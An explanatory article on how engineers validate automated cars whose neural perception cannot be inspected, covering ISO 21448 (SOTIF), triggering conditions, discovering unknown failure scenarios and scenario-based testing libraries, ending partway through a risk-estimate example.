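# Validating automated driving when the perception network cannot be inspected: SOTIF, scenario testing and safety cases

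## How an automated car perceives the road, and why its perception is hard to inspect

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole task of driving while engaged: steering, controlling speed, watching the surroundings and responding to them. Its perception component turns sensor data into a description of road users, objects and free space. In current vehicles, neural networks do much of this work. A neural network is a program that computes its output using millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure sets the weights from examples, and no programmer writes rules for what a pedestrian or a lorry looks like. The networks work well enough that companies now run taxis without drivers, but the engineers who must show that a vehicle is safe cannot inspect a network and tell why it produced a given output.

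How much harm a perception error can do depends partly on whether a person is ready to correct it. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually cited as *J3016*, defines six levels of driving automation by the roles of person and system. Level 0 is no automation. A Level 1 feature controls either steering or speed and a Level 2 feature controls both, while the driver supervises. From Level 3 upwards the system performs the complete driving task, and only these levels count as an ADS. A Level 3 system can still ask a person to take over, and it keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request. A Level 4 system cannot rely on a person to take over, so when it cannot continue it brings the car to a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop, for instance on the shoulder with the hazard lights flashing. Level 5 removes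 the limits on where and when the system can drive. The level belongs to the feature engaged, so one car can operate at Level 2 in town and at Level 3 on a motorway.

Below Level 5, a driving system is limited to its operational design domain (ODD), the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which the developer designed it. One of SAE International's examples is a Level 3 feature for dense motorway traffic. When the traffic clears, the car is outside its ODD even though it is still on the motorway, and a person must drive. The car often needs perception to determine whether it is still inside its ODD, because its sensors have to detect conditions such as fog and roadworks.

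### One camera frame, from lens to brake

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the conventional design of an automated car as a chain of modules for sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control. Each module passes a defined output to the next. A separate layer works out the car's position on a map.

The chain starts with a camera frame, which for a two-megapixel camera is about six million numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. The detector, a neural network, multiplies and adds these numbers through many layers of weights and produces a list of possible objects. A typical entry has a box (four numbers for position and size in the image), a class such as pedestrian, cyclist or car, and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Further software merges overlapping boxes and discards entries with confidence scores below a threshold.

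The threshold is a compromise between missing real objects and reacting to false ones. If the woman scores 0.45, a threshold of 0.5 removes her from the list, although the network did respond to her. A threshold of 0.3 keeps her, but it also keeps shadows and advertising posters that score 0.35, so the car brakes unnecessarily more often. The score is also not a reliable measure of how likely the detector is to be right. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, note that networks can assign high confidence to physically impossible objects, such as pedestrians floating in mid-air.

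Fusion then combines the camera's list with data from other sensors. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, explains what each kind of sensor adds in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Lidar, a laser scanner, measures three-dimensional geometry. Cameras read signs and the colour of traffic lights. Radar measures velocity and works through rain, fog and dust. Tracking links the detections from successive frames into one object with a speed and a direction. A tracker commonly waits for a few consistent detections before it reports a new object, so that an error in a single frame doesn't trigger the brakes. At 50 km/h, the car travels about 1.4 metres for every tenth of a second the tracker waits.

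The prediction module uses the tracked objects to forecast where each road user will be over the next several seconds. The planner then chooses a path and a speed, and the control layer converts them into commands for steering, throttle and brakes. In this design, the planner uses only the list of objects, not the image. If the woman is missing from the list, the planner will produce a plan suited to an empty road. But engineers can record the list and compare it with what was actually in the street.

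### How training produces a detector

To train the network, people first draw boxes around the objects in a large collection of images and name each object. The network starts with arbitrary weights, so its first boxes are arbitrary too. A formula called the loss function measures how far the network's boxes and classes are from the human labels. An algorithm calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the loss. After a very large number of these steps, the boxes mostly match the labels. The developers then run the detector on labelled images that they kept out of training and count the objects it finds and misses.

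The labelled images therefore replace the specification that ordinary software would have. Salay and Czarnecki (2018) argue in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* that the images are a poor substitute. A specification covers every possible input, including inputs nobody has listed, whereas a training set is a finite sample that is not guaranteed to represent the rest. Even a representative sample will contain few dangerous situations, because they are rare. The network may also learn incidental details of the images, and the streets may change after training ends.

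Suppose the woman steps out and the detector returns no box, although the camera works, the processor carries out every multiplication correctly, and the software is the version the developer approved. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety, does not cover this case because the detector is running exactly as built. The standard addresses unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, such as a broken camera cable or a corrupted memory cell. Developers identify the hazards that a malfunction could cause, rate them, derive safety goals, and break the goals down into hardware and software requirements, with stricter methods where the risk is higher. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) explains that ISO 26262 assumes the function is safe as long as it works as intended. ISO concedes that a miss like this could be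 called a systematic fault if the term is read broadly, but prescribes separate measures for such functional insufficiencies in the newer ISO 21448.

### What is opaque about it

A component is opaque if people can observe its outputs but cannot tell from its code or weights why it produced them. The developer of a perception network can print every weight, but nobody can trace a requirement to particular weights. In conventional braking software, a reviewer can trace a requirement about pedal position to particular lines of code and check them. The requirement "detect every pedestrian within 60 metres" cannot be traced this way, because the same weights also help detect cars, cyclists and dustbins.

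Even if the network were readable, it would still be hard to specify what counts as a pedestrian. Salay and Czarnecki ask, "What is the specification for recognizing a pedestrian?" People learn such categories largely from examples, and rules capture them only in part. A few partial rules exist. For example, *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) suggests that a system could reject any "pedestrian" more than nine feet tall. That rule removes some false alarms but does not help the system detect the woman between the vans.

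Salay and Czarnecki estimated what share of the methods recommended by ISO 26262 would still apply under each difficulty, giving double weight to the highly recommended ones. They did this for verification (checking a design or program against its specification, for example by inspection) and for testing. With a readable implementation but no specification, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods still apply. With a specification but an unreadable implementation, 26 per cent of the verification methods and 97 per cent of the testing methods still apply. These shares do not measure how much each method contributes to safety. The estimates also cover the two difficulties separately, while a pedestrian detector has both.

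Opacity rules out most reading and reviewing of the perception network but hardly interferes with testing. The lack of a specification does make testing harder, because a tester has to know the right answer. A person can supply that answer for a single image by looking at it, which makes labelled test sets possible, but nobody can supply it for every image a car might encounter.

An engineer might know three different things about a detector: how it behaves on tested inputs, the conditions under which it fails, and why it fails. In an invented example, a detector finds 9,940 of the 10,000 pedestrians in a test set. This result supports conclusions about similar pictures, but doesn't show which pictures the network treats as similar. If most of the sixty misses are people under open umbrellas after dark, the developer can collect more such images or keep the car off the road on wet nights,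 though the detector may also fail under other conditions. Knowing the cause lets the engineer predict failures without having test images of them. If the network depends on the outline of head and shoulders, it will probably also miss someone carrying a mattress at noon in dry weather.

Testing shows the first directly and, with enough failures to compare, much of the second. Causes are much harder to infer from outputs alone, since several explanations can fit the same sixty misses. Pavlitska and colleagues consider the lack of explainability only indirectly hazardous, because developers who cannot validate or debug a model may fail to discover its failure modes.

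### When there is no list of objects to check

The description so far assumes that perception passes the planner a list of objects. Newer systems make this interface less distinct or remove it. One reason is that a detector can score well on detection and still serve the planner poorly. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of the field, treats this mismatch as the origin of end-to-end driving. Training an end-to-end model uses the error in the final path or steering command to adjust weights throughout the network, including those that process the pixels, so the network develops whatever internal representation best reduces that error.

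Two systems in current use show the approach. Nebot and Berrio Perez, whose account is favourable, report that Tesla's Full Self-Driving version 12, released in 2024, replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code with a single network from camera input to vehicle controls. Tesla's robotaxi pilot in Austin, Texas, which started in June 2025, used the same architecture. The president of Wayve, a London company, told Auto Express that the company also builds one network from sensors to driving actions. Wayve and the ride-hailing company Uber began carrying passengers with this system in London on 3 September 2026 (Wayve, 2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *Uber, Wayve launch London’s first robotaxi service* (2026) gives the authorised fleet as 15 cars, all with safety drivers, one of whom briefly took control at a junction during a press demonstration.

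"End-to-end" covers more than one design, though. Some methods have no separate perception step, while others, as *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) points out, keep object detection as an auxiliary task. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov, quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, says the phrase describes a training strategy, not an architecture. Waymo's own system fits that description. The company's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model trained end to end in which one component fuses camera, lidar and radar data and passes on both explicit objects and embeddings, which are lists of numbers whose meaning is determined by training, not by engineers.

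Waymo presents this as the answer to the black-box problem, and it has a commercial interest in the comparison with its rivals. The design does help, because engineers who know what was in the street can check whether the woman is on the list of objects. But the list is only part of what the later stages receive. They also receive the embeddings, which nobody can read. A single network is harder still to inspect. If the car stops before reaching the woman, engineers cannot tell from the stop alone whether the model responded to her or to the brake lights of the car ahead. An auxiliary display of detected objects would not settle the question either, because the driving output may not depend on what the display shows.

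### The question that follows

Engineers and researchers disagree about whether searching a vehicle's behaviour for unsafe scenarios can take the place of understanding its perception. Some engineers would cover traffic systematically, with a library of scenarios broad enough that anything in the ODD resembles a test the vehicle has already passed. Others prefer falsification, an automated search that steers simulated traffic towards situations in which the vehicle breaks a stated safety requirement. Companies with large fleets point to the miles they have driven on real roads, where cars can meet hazards that nobody had to imagine beforehand. Interpretability researchers want to examine the network because knowing the cause of a failure lets them predict others that no test has yet produced. Some engineers follow an older practice of assuming that the network will sometimes be wrong and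 limiting what depends on it, with independent sensors, simple checks and a safe way to stop. Advocates of the safety case hold that a developer must argue for the safety of the whole system, using several kinds of evidence, and keep monitoring whether the argument still holds once the cars are in traffic.

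## ISO 21448 and hazards that arise without a fault

ISO 21448 is the car industry's standard for hazards that arise while every part of the car works as built. ISO (2022) defines the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies, meaning gaps in the specification or limits of performance. The standard applies to emergency brakes and to driving automation from Level 1 to Level 5, wherever safety depends on complex sensors and algorithms to perceive the surroundings. It explicitly covers insufficiencies in AI algorithms. It excludes hacking, injuries that the technology causes directly (such as eye damage from a lidar beam), and functions like airbags, for which engineers already have trusted methods.

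ISO first issued this guidance in January 2019 as a "publicly available specification", which needs less agreement among members than a full standard. The 54-page document dealt mainly with emergency braking and driver assistance at Levels 1 and 2. The full standard, published in June 2022, has 181 pages. It covers all levels of automation, reworks the definitions of how hazards arise, and adds a clause on monitoring vehicles once customers are using them. A second edition is at an early stage. DIN's *Road vehicles*, a project page of the German standards institute, gives 14 October 2025 as the start of the work, and ISO opened a study of the working draft on 3 July 2026. The scope statement still matches the 2022 text word for word.

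### How a condition becomes a hazard

In a hypothetical case, a driverless taxi's emergency brake relies on a forward camera and a neural detector. The taxi is travelling west at 50 km/h shortly before sunset when a man crosses the road directly in front of the sun, and the detector misses him.

In ISO's causal model, the low sun is the triggering condition, a specific condition of the scenario that sets off the system's reaction. It is dangerous only in combination with a functional insufficiency, here the inability of the camera and detector to pick out people reliably in glare. Together they produce an output insufficiency, a wrong result from one element of the system. In this example, the detector returns no box for the man. The taxi then keeps driving when it should brake, which is the hazardous behaviour. ISO always describes hazardous behaviour at the level of the whole vehicle.

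Harm also requires somebody to be in the taxi's path and nobody to gain control of the situation in time. ISO treats these circumstances as contributing factors, not as the source of the harm, so a detector that is blind in glare has the same insufficiency on an empty road. Harm can also occur if the detector finds the man late rather than missing him completely. If the brake responds half a second after detection and then slows the taxi at 7 m/s², the taxi needs about 21 metres to stop. Detecting him at 40 metres leaves a comfortable margin. If glare delays detection until he is 15 metres away, the taxi hits him at about 32 km/h.

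ISO divides functional insufficiencies into two kinds. An insufficiency of specification is a specification, possibly incomplete, that contributes to hazardous behaviour under some triggering condition. One of ISO's examples is a system that cannot process an unusual road sign because the specification left it out. A performance insufficiency is a limit of technical capability, such as a sensor's range or the computer's speed. The taxi has an insufficiency of specification if its developers never required the brake to work with the sun near the horizon, because the system could then meet every written requirement and still hit the man. If they wrote that requirement and the system falls short of it, the taxi has a performance insufficiency.

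An incomplete specification calls for a new requirement, while a performance limit calls for a better component. The two are harder to tell apart in a trained detector because labelled images largely serve as its specification. If the training set contained very few people photographed against the sun, an engineer could reasonably call that either an incomplete specification or a performance limit.

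Harm often requires more than one insufficiency. If the taxi also had a radar that could trigger the brake by itself, the car would hit the man only if both the camera and the radar missed him. ISO calls this a multiple-point functional insufficiency. Its worked example is a Level 2 motorway assistant with a camera that watches the driver. Harm occurs only if one condition makes the car steer wrongly, the driver is inattentive, and another condition keeps the camera from detecting this inattention. ISO counts the inattention as "indirect misuse" because it prevents the driver from correcting the steering error but doesn't cause the error. Misuse can also be a triggering condition itself, for instance when a driver switches on a motorway feature in town and the car doesn't stop at a stop sign.

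### The four scenario areas

ISO 21448 sorts the scenarios a car may meet by whether the developer knows of them and whether the car behaves hazardously in them. Area 1 contains known scenarios that are not hazardous, Area 2 known hazardous ones, Area 3 unknown hazardous ones, and Area 4 unknown scenarios that are not hazardous. *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies* (Adee, 2023), a doctoral thesis written at the supplier Bosch, summarises the developer's aim as enlarging Area 1 and shrinking Areas 2 and 3 until the remaining risk is acceptable.

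The scenario of a man crossing in front of the taxi at sunset belongs to Area 3 (unknown and hazardous) until someone drives the taxi into a sunset. A test driver's report moves it to Area 2 (known and hazardous), and a successful modification to the system moves it to Area 1 (known and not hazardous). Testing also finds many harmless scenarios from Area 4 (unknown and not hazardous).

Adee distinguishes three ways in which a scenario can be unknown. The developers may have listed a condition, such as low sun, without knowing how the system responds to it, for example because nobody has tested the new camera in it. They may never have thought of the condition, such as sunlight reflected from wet tram rails. Or the system may fail when two conditions that it handles separately, such as low sun and a dirty windscreen, occur together.

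Nobody can count the scenarios in Area 3, and the number of discoveries is an ambiguous guide to its size. Finding ten new failures in a month removes ten scenarios from Area 3, but also suggests that it was larger than the developers had thought. The decision in ISO's flowchart therefore depends on whether the chance of meeting an unknown scenario that leads to hazardous behaviour is small enough.

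### Clauses 5 to 13 on the road to release

The standard's requirements are in clauses 5 to 13. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) summarises them. The study is by the Technical University of Darmstadt and the supplier Continental.

**Clause 5** covers specification and design. The taxi's developers describe what the brake must do, at which speeds and in which conditions, along with its sensors and known limits. They might write that the brake must stop the taxi for a pedestrian at speeds up to 50 km/h in daylight.

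Clause 6 requires developers to identify hazardous behaviour and judge its risk. For example, the car can fail to brake for a pedestrian or brake when nothing is there. Developers may drop a behaviour from the analysis only if every hazard it creates is either generally controllable or harmless. If the car has an attentive driver, they might argue that a failure to brake is controllable because the driver can still brake, but a driverless taxi has nobody to do this. For this reason, Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues (2023) gave their driverless test robot the worst controllability rating throughout in *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions*.

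The same clause requires an acceptance criterion, the level of risk below which the system counts as acceptably safe. ISO allows several principles for setting one, including that the risk be as low as reasonably practicable and that the system prevent more harm than it causes. In the standard's emergency-brake example, the system must not brake without cause more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. Betschinske and colleagues consider this benchmark strict in one respect, since many unneeded stops end without a collision. It is also lenient, since it ignores the rear-end collisions that the emergency brake fails to prevent.

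For the missed pedestrian, the company might require that the taxi hit no more people per kilometre than human drivers do on the same streets. The taxi uses the same detector to meet this criterion and the one for needless braking, so lowering the confidence threshold to help meet the first can make it fail the second.

Clause 7 covers the search for potential functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions, for which ISO recommends adapted versions of established safety analyses. With a cause tree, analysts work backwards from the collision through combinations of causes. With failure mode and effects analysis, they examine how each component could go wrong. With system-theoretic process analysis, they start from unsafe control actions, such as not braking when a collision is imminent, and look for the circumstances that could produce them.

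Adee criticises all three as tools for driving on open roads. Cause trees usually treat basic causes as independent, although the weather affects both the light and the road surface. Failure mode analysis considers single failures, but perception often fails under several influences together. System-theoretic analysis cannot represent chance. The search must also extend beyond the parts that ISO 26262 marks as critical. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) uses case studies to argue that dangerous perception deficiencies can arise in components rated "QM", for which ISO 26262 requires only ordinary quality management.

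Expósito Jiménez and colleagues give an example of the output of such a search. Their robot has four lidars and an emergency brake, and it must stop for a stationary object on a dry road in clear weather. With the speed and braking values they assume, their formula gives a minimum distance of about 40 metres. They then add one condition at a time from a database of weather, light and road conditions. Heavy snow, defined as visibility below 500 metres and precipitation above 5 millimetres an hour, could cut the lidars' range until the robot cannot stop in time. They rate the severity at 2 on a scale from 0 to 3 and exposure at the lowest of four levels, and they propose adding radar. Heavy fog could have the opposite effect, because the lidars may register the droplets as an object. Heavy rain lengthens the braking distance even if perception is perfect. These entries are based on discussion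 among experts and developers about what they expect to go wrong.

An entry for the taxi would list the sun's height and direction as the condition, a washed-out image as the probable cause and a collision as the effect. The clause ends with a decision on whether the system's response to each condition is acceptable, and in the taxi's case it is not.

**Clause 8** deals with modifications. The developers could fit a camera that handles bright light better, retrain the detector on more sunset images, add a different sensor or restrict when the taxi drives. Adee lists time-of-day restrictions to avoid camera blindness among the standard's measures. A lower speed would also help, because at 30 km/h, with the same braking values, the taxi stops in about 9 metres. After any such change, the developers update the specification and repeat the analysis.

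Clause 9 covers the plan for verification and validation. Developers choose test methods and set validation targets, the values that testing must reach to show that the acceptance criterion is met. ISO's example is an endurance run of a stated number of hours without hazardous behaviour. Annex C contains a formula for converting an acceptance criterion into a test distance.

**Clause 10** covers the evaluation of known scenarios. The developers test sensing, planning and actuation separately and then together. For example, they could run the detector on recorded sunset images, give the planner a pedestrian who appears late, measure the brakes on a rig, and then drive the complete taxi towards a dummy on a test track at dusk. The combined risk from known scenarios has to meet the acceptance criterion, and no single known scenario may pose an unreasonable risk.

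Clause 11 covers unknown scenarios, using methods such as randomised inputs, exploratory drives on real roads and long-term fleet tests. These might show that the retrained detector now copes with sunsets but misses people in morning mist lit from behind. The team would then treat the mist as a known hazardous scenario and return to the modifications.

Under **clause 12**, reviewers examine the accumulated results and the argument that SOTIF has been achieved, and recommend for or against release. **Clause 13**, added in 2022, requires a process for monitoring the cars in use, partly to check the estimate of residual risk made at release. Streets also change after testing. For example, a new glass office block can reflect low sun into a street that used to be in shade, creating a triggering condition that did not exist when the company tested the taxi there.

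### What opacity does to the causal chain

The chain from condition through insufficiency to hazardous behaviour works best when an engineer can establish the insufficiency independently of the failure. For example, a bench test can show, without a pedestrian in view, that a camera's sensor saturates above a certain brightness. The engineer can then predict trouble at tunnel exits and when the camera faces oncoming headlights.

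Engineers usually cannot make an equivalent measurement on a neural detector. They notice that it misses people against low sun and record a performance insufficiency, perhaps "unreliable pedestrian detection in glare". This entry is the middle term of the chain and the only explanation they can give for the failures, but it merely restates what they observed at the two ends.

In ISO's own illustration, an emergency brake on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead. ISO describes the triggering condition as the circumstance that leads to the misidentification, and lists "low accuracy of perception or misclassification by algorithm" as possible insufficiencies. Neither description identifies anything about the algorithm that someone could have found before it misread a sign. Adee reproduces a similar example from the standard, in which a motorway pilot fails to brake. The insufficiency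 is that it wrongly determines no collision is imminent because it has inadequate information about the obstacle. The triggering conditions are a badly mounted or blocked sensor and a delayed message, all of which an engineer can inspect. The example does not cover a network misreading clear images that arrive on time.

The definitions permit this. ISO counts a limitation as a functional insufficiency only if it contributes to hazardous behaviour or to a failure to deal with misuse. Until someone establishes that link, the limitation is only "potential". A defender of the standard can reasonably reply that safety engineers need to know when a system fails more than how it fails. If tests show that detection gets worse when the sun is ahead of the car and within ten degrees of the horizon, the company can slow the taxi in those conditions without a theory of how the network works.

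The opacity is also limited to part of the chain. Engineers can replay the camera frames from the failed test. If a person can easily see the man in them, the camera captured him and the detector missed him, so the insufficiency is in the detector. Engineers still cannot tell why the detector missed him.

The reason the detector misses people in front of a low sun matters once the developers claim to have repaired it. The detector may rely on the colour and texture of clothing, which aren't visible against the sun. In that case, it would also miss someone standing in front of a bright shop window at night. Retraining on sunset images might teach it to recognise dark silhouettes in general, or only silhouettes next to an orange sky. It would pass the clause 10 tests on sunset images either way. The developers would then move low sun from Area 2 to Area 1, while the shop window might remain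 unnoticed in Area 3.

Researchers have tried to make the middle term more specific by listing typical weaknesses of neural networks. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, which covers 51 papers, name unpredictable reactions to new events and inconsistent reactions to similar inputs as limits that can lead to performance insufficiencies. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023), a paper by Bosch researchers, organises the safety work around such weaknesses, which it calls "safety concerns", and fits them to ISO 21448. These lists help a developer decide what to test, but they describe networks as a class, so the developer cannot use them to establish which weakness made a particular detector miss a particular man.

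The standard's specific guidance on machine learning is in its informative annexes, which developers need not follow. The 2019 specification had about two pages on "off-line training", meaning training a network before it goes into the car, and about three on testing perception systems. The 2021 draft of the full standard had about six pages on the implications of machine learning and ten on perception testing, with further guidance on sampling scenario parameters and reducing validation testing. ISO 21448 calls for training and test data that approximate the real world well, but gives no practical procedure for collecting them.

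The bibliography of the 2022 edition lists three works on explaining what networks have learned, including one on "Clever Hans" predictors, which reach correct answers for the wrong reasons. The committee therefore knew of the problem, but citing these works does not oblige developers to address it. In *AI and Functional Safety*, Simkin (2023) lists the machine-learning annex alongside ISO/PAS 8800, a separate document on artificial intelligence in road vehicles.

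### Finding conditions that nobody had listed

If engineers know an insufficiency only through the conditions that expose it, a missing condition is a serious gap. Adee mainly criticizes ISO 21448 for listing factors that may matter, such as rain and snow, without giving concrete steps for measuring their effect on perception or arguing that the list is complete. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and colleagues, 2023) proposes a statistical method for extending the list by searching for scenes in which perception errors are more surprising than the known conditions can explain.

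The test car had four roof-mounted lidars and a neural network that detected other vehicles. Most of the recordings came from European motorways. A vehicle counted as missed if people had labelled it in the data but no detection matched it.

Two experts drew a diagram of the conditions they expected to make the detector miss vehicles. They expected a vehicle to be easier to miss if another object hides part of it, if it lies partly outside the field of view, or if there are reflections. They expected weather to act indirectly, through the road surface and the light. Adee and colleagues turned the diagram into a Bayesian network by adding probabilities, which they calculated from counts in four fifths of the data. In a hypothetical example, if 200 vehicles share one combination of conditions and the detector misses 60 of them, the probability of a miss under those conditions is 0.3.

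They then looked at the remaining fifth. For each vehicle, they took the probability that the network assigned to what happened and calculated the share of outcomes in the training data that were at least as improbable. This share is the p-value, and it would be low for missing a fully visible vehicle without reflections. At a threshold of 5 per cent, about 5 per cent of vehicles should look unusual by chance, so they flagged scenes in which more did.

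On average, this selected 3.68 per cent of the test scenes, few enough for people to look at. The experts examined 62 scenes from the run that flagged the most scenes for missed vehicles. They could suggest no new condition in 29, but noted candidates in the other 33, often several to a scene. Dense traffic and unusual vehicle dimensions each appeared 20 times, and cars loaded on a trailer appeared five times. Eight notes concerned mistakes in the human labels, so some of the apparent perception errors may not have been the detector's.

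Adee and colleagues checked a candidate condition by adding it to the diagram, recalculating the probabilities and counting the flagged scenes again. If the number falls, the new condition accounts for some of the surprises.

| Condition added | What it might explain | Change in flagged scenes | Experts' conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic density | Missed vehicles | −24.5% | Accepted |
| Traffic density | Occlusion | −49.5% | Accepted |
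| Traffic density | Reflection | +7.8% | Rejected |
| Motorway or urban road | Missed vehicles | −4.2% | Inconclusive |
| Whether the vehicle was parked, stopped or moving | Missed vehicles | +29.0% | Rejected |

The method found a condition, traffic density, that the experts had overlooked in their original diagram. Adding a condition to the diagram also does not automatically reduce the number of flagged scenes, as the last row shows. But the 24.5 per cent reduction is in the number of unexplained scenes, and the detector missed just as many vehicles as before.

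The data limit how far the result extends. Adee and colleagues report about twenty thousand instances in one place, but 199,645 motorway points and 863 urban ones in another. On the larger count, urban driving makes up less than half a per cent of the data, which is why the experts reached no conclusion about road type. The data were split randomly into training and test sets, so the test scenes would rarely contain anything unlike the training scenes. Adee and colleagues also acknowledge that traffic density may be a proxy for a factor they did not record.

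The method needs an expert to recognise the condition in a flagged scene and someone to label it throughout the data before anyone can test it. Adee and colleagues could not test the cars on trailers because the data had no labels for them. In the taxi's case, an expert might notice glare in the flagged images, but scenes with a condition that affects the network and that a human viewer would not recognise would remain unexplained.

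The method also does not supply the middle steps of the causal chain. In their diagram, Adee and colleagues treat the missed vehicle itself as the performance limitation and draw an arrow to it directly from traffic density. A developer would know from this to test the detector in heavy traffic, but would still have to guess whether it misses vehicles because they are close together, because they hide one another, or because the training data contained too few traffic jams.

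## The case for covering traffic with a library of scenarios

Most driving is uneventful, so a developer learns little from an hour in steady motorway traffic about what the car will do when somebody pulls out in front of it. Supporters of scenario-based testing therefore want developers to collect the situations that matter, describe them in a common form and test the car in them. A developer can then repeat a dangerous situation after every software update and show a regulator which tests the car has passed. In *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018) proposed this as an alternative to validation by distance driven, which they considered too expensive for higher levels of automation.

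### One cut-in at three levels of detail

Suppose an automated car is driving in the left lane of a motorway. In the right lane, a slower car catches up with a lorry and pulls out in front of the automated car. Engineers call this a cut-in, and Menzel and colleagues would describe it at three levels.

The functional scenario is a description in words, like the one just given, that experts can discuss early in development when they are looking for hazards. The logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and ranges. In this example, the automated car might travel at 80 to 130 km/h and the other car at 60 to 100 km/h, with a gap of 5 to 50 metres and a sideways speed of up to 1.8 metres per second. Engineers can add a probability distribution for each parameter, a condition (the other car must be slower) or a correlation, such as one between lane width and curve radius. The concrete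 scenario fixes every value, for example 100 km/h, 70 km/h, 20 metres and 1.8 metres per second.

Only a concrete scenario can run in a simulator or on a test track. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) calls such a scenario a test case once engineers add a criterion for passing, such as "no collision". *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) distinguishes concrete scenarios that fix whole trajectories from those that fix only attributes. If only attributes are fixed, two tests that share the four values above could still differ in the other car's exact path.

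### The six PEGASUS layers

Engineers can compare scenarios only if all the scenarios describe the surroundings in the same way. PEGASUS, a German research project on motorway driving, divided the surroundings into six layers. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado, 2026) calls this the most widely adopted model of its kind. *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic* (Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) extended it to towns. The paper also made the model more consistent, because successive publications had moved items between layers.

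| Layer | Contents | In the cut-in |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Road network and traffic guidance | Lanes, markings, permanent signs | Two straight lanes with a dashed line |
| 2. Roadside structures | Buildings, vegetation, guardrails | A steel guardrail |
| 3. Temporary modifications | Roadworks signs, covered markings | None |
| 4. Dynamic objects | Vehicles, pedestrians, animals | The cars, the lorry and their movements |
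| 5. Environmental conditions | Light, rain, wind, wet or icy road | Dry road, low sun ahead |
| 6. Digital information | State of traffic lights and switchable signs, radio messages | An electronic sign showing 120 km/h |

In the earlier motorway version, which *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (2021) summarises, traffic infrastructure had the second layer to itself.

Scholtes and colleagues insist that the description must not depend on any particular road user. They therefore leave out the friction coefficient, which depends on the tyre as well as the road, and occlusion, which depends on the observer's position. An engineer can calculate both later for a given car. This rule lets different manufacturers use the same scenario, but it causes difficulties when perception is under test.

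### How engineers fill a library

One way to build a scenario library is to combine the possibilities systematically. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver 3.0* (2022) combines three kinds of motorway section (plain, merging and branching), two behaviours of the automated car and four categories of surrounding traffic to produce 24 motorway scenarios. Ordinary roads and junctions bring the total to 58, which the association compares with German, American and Japanese accident data to look for gaps. The committee's leaders came from Toyota, Honda and Nissan, and the association offers the framework to its members as a shared basis for work from planning to evaluation. This version leaves scenarios for pedestrians and other vulnerable road users to a later one.

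Crash records add situations that have hurt people. But almost all of them involve human drivers, who seldom brake hard because they mistake a guardrail's shadow for an obstacle, so the records are a weaker guide to a detector's errors.

The third source of scenarios is recorded traffic. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) shows how software can find a cut-in in recordings from production Mercedes-Benz cars. The software tracks each vehicle's position along and across its lane, and assigns the vehicle to a new lane when its centre crosses the marking. It gives the vehicle one lengthwise action, such as slowing down, and one sideways action, such as changing lane, at every moment, and counts a certain sequence of these actions as a cut-in. It then fits a curve, such as a polynomial with six coefficients, to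 the movement during each action, and a simulator can reconstruct the manoeuvre from these curves. Engineers can file the result under a logical scenario whose ranges contain its values, or create a new one if none fits, as *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021) describes.

Reichenbächer and colleagues want to record traffic with customers' cars because they doubt that fixed roadside cameras can give a representative sample. But the recordings contain the output of the cars' own sensors, so a vehicle that those sensors missed will also be missing from the library unless there is another record of the drive.

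Several such libraries are in use. In *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025) list StreetWise, a database from their own Dutch research institute, TNO, along with Safety Pool, ADScene and scenario.center. Because one library usually covers a limited region in its own format, the European project SUNRISE built a common interface that lets a developer enter the ODD and retrieve matching scenarios from several databases at once. The number of entries is a poor basis for comparing libraries, since a single functional scenario in the Japanese catalogue stands for any number of concrete ones.

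### From test results to a risk estimate

A library of recorded traffic can also show how often each scenario occurs, which engineers call its exposure. Op den Camp and de Gelder use exposure to estimate the risk of the whole system. In its simplest form, the estimate is

R = Σ Eᵢ × Pᵢ × Sᵢ

where Eᵢ is the exposure to scenario i, Pᵢ the probability that the car crashes in it, and Sᵢ the severity of the crash. Exposure comes from the recordings, while crash probability and severity come from simulation. For a logical scenario with continuous ranges, the sum becomes an integral over the parameter values. The following figures are invented.

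| Scenario | Exposure per million km | Crash probability | Serious injuries per crash | Serious injuries per million km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-in, gap over 20 m | 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 0.05 | 0.0005 |
| Cut-in, gap under 20 m | 500 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| Car ahead changes lane and reveals a stopped car | 5 | 1 in 100 | 0.5 | 0.025 |

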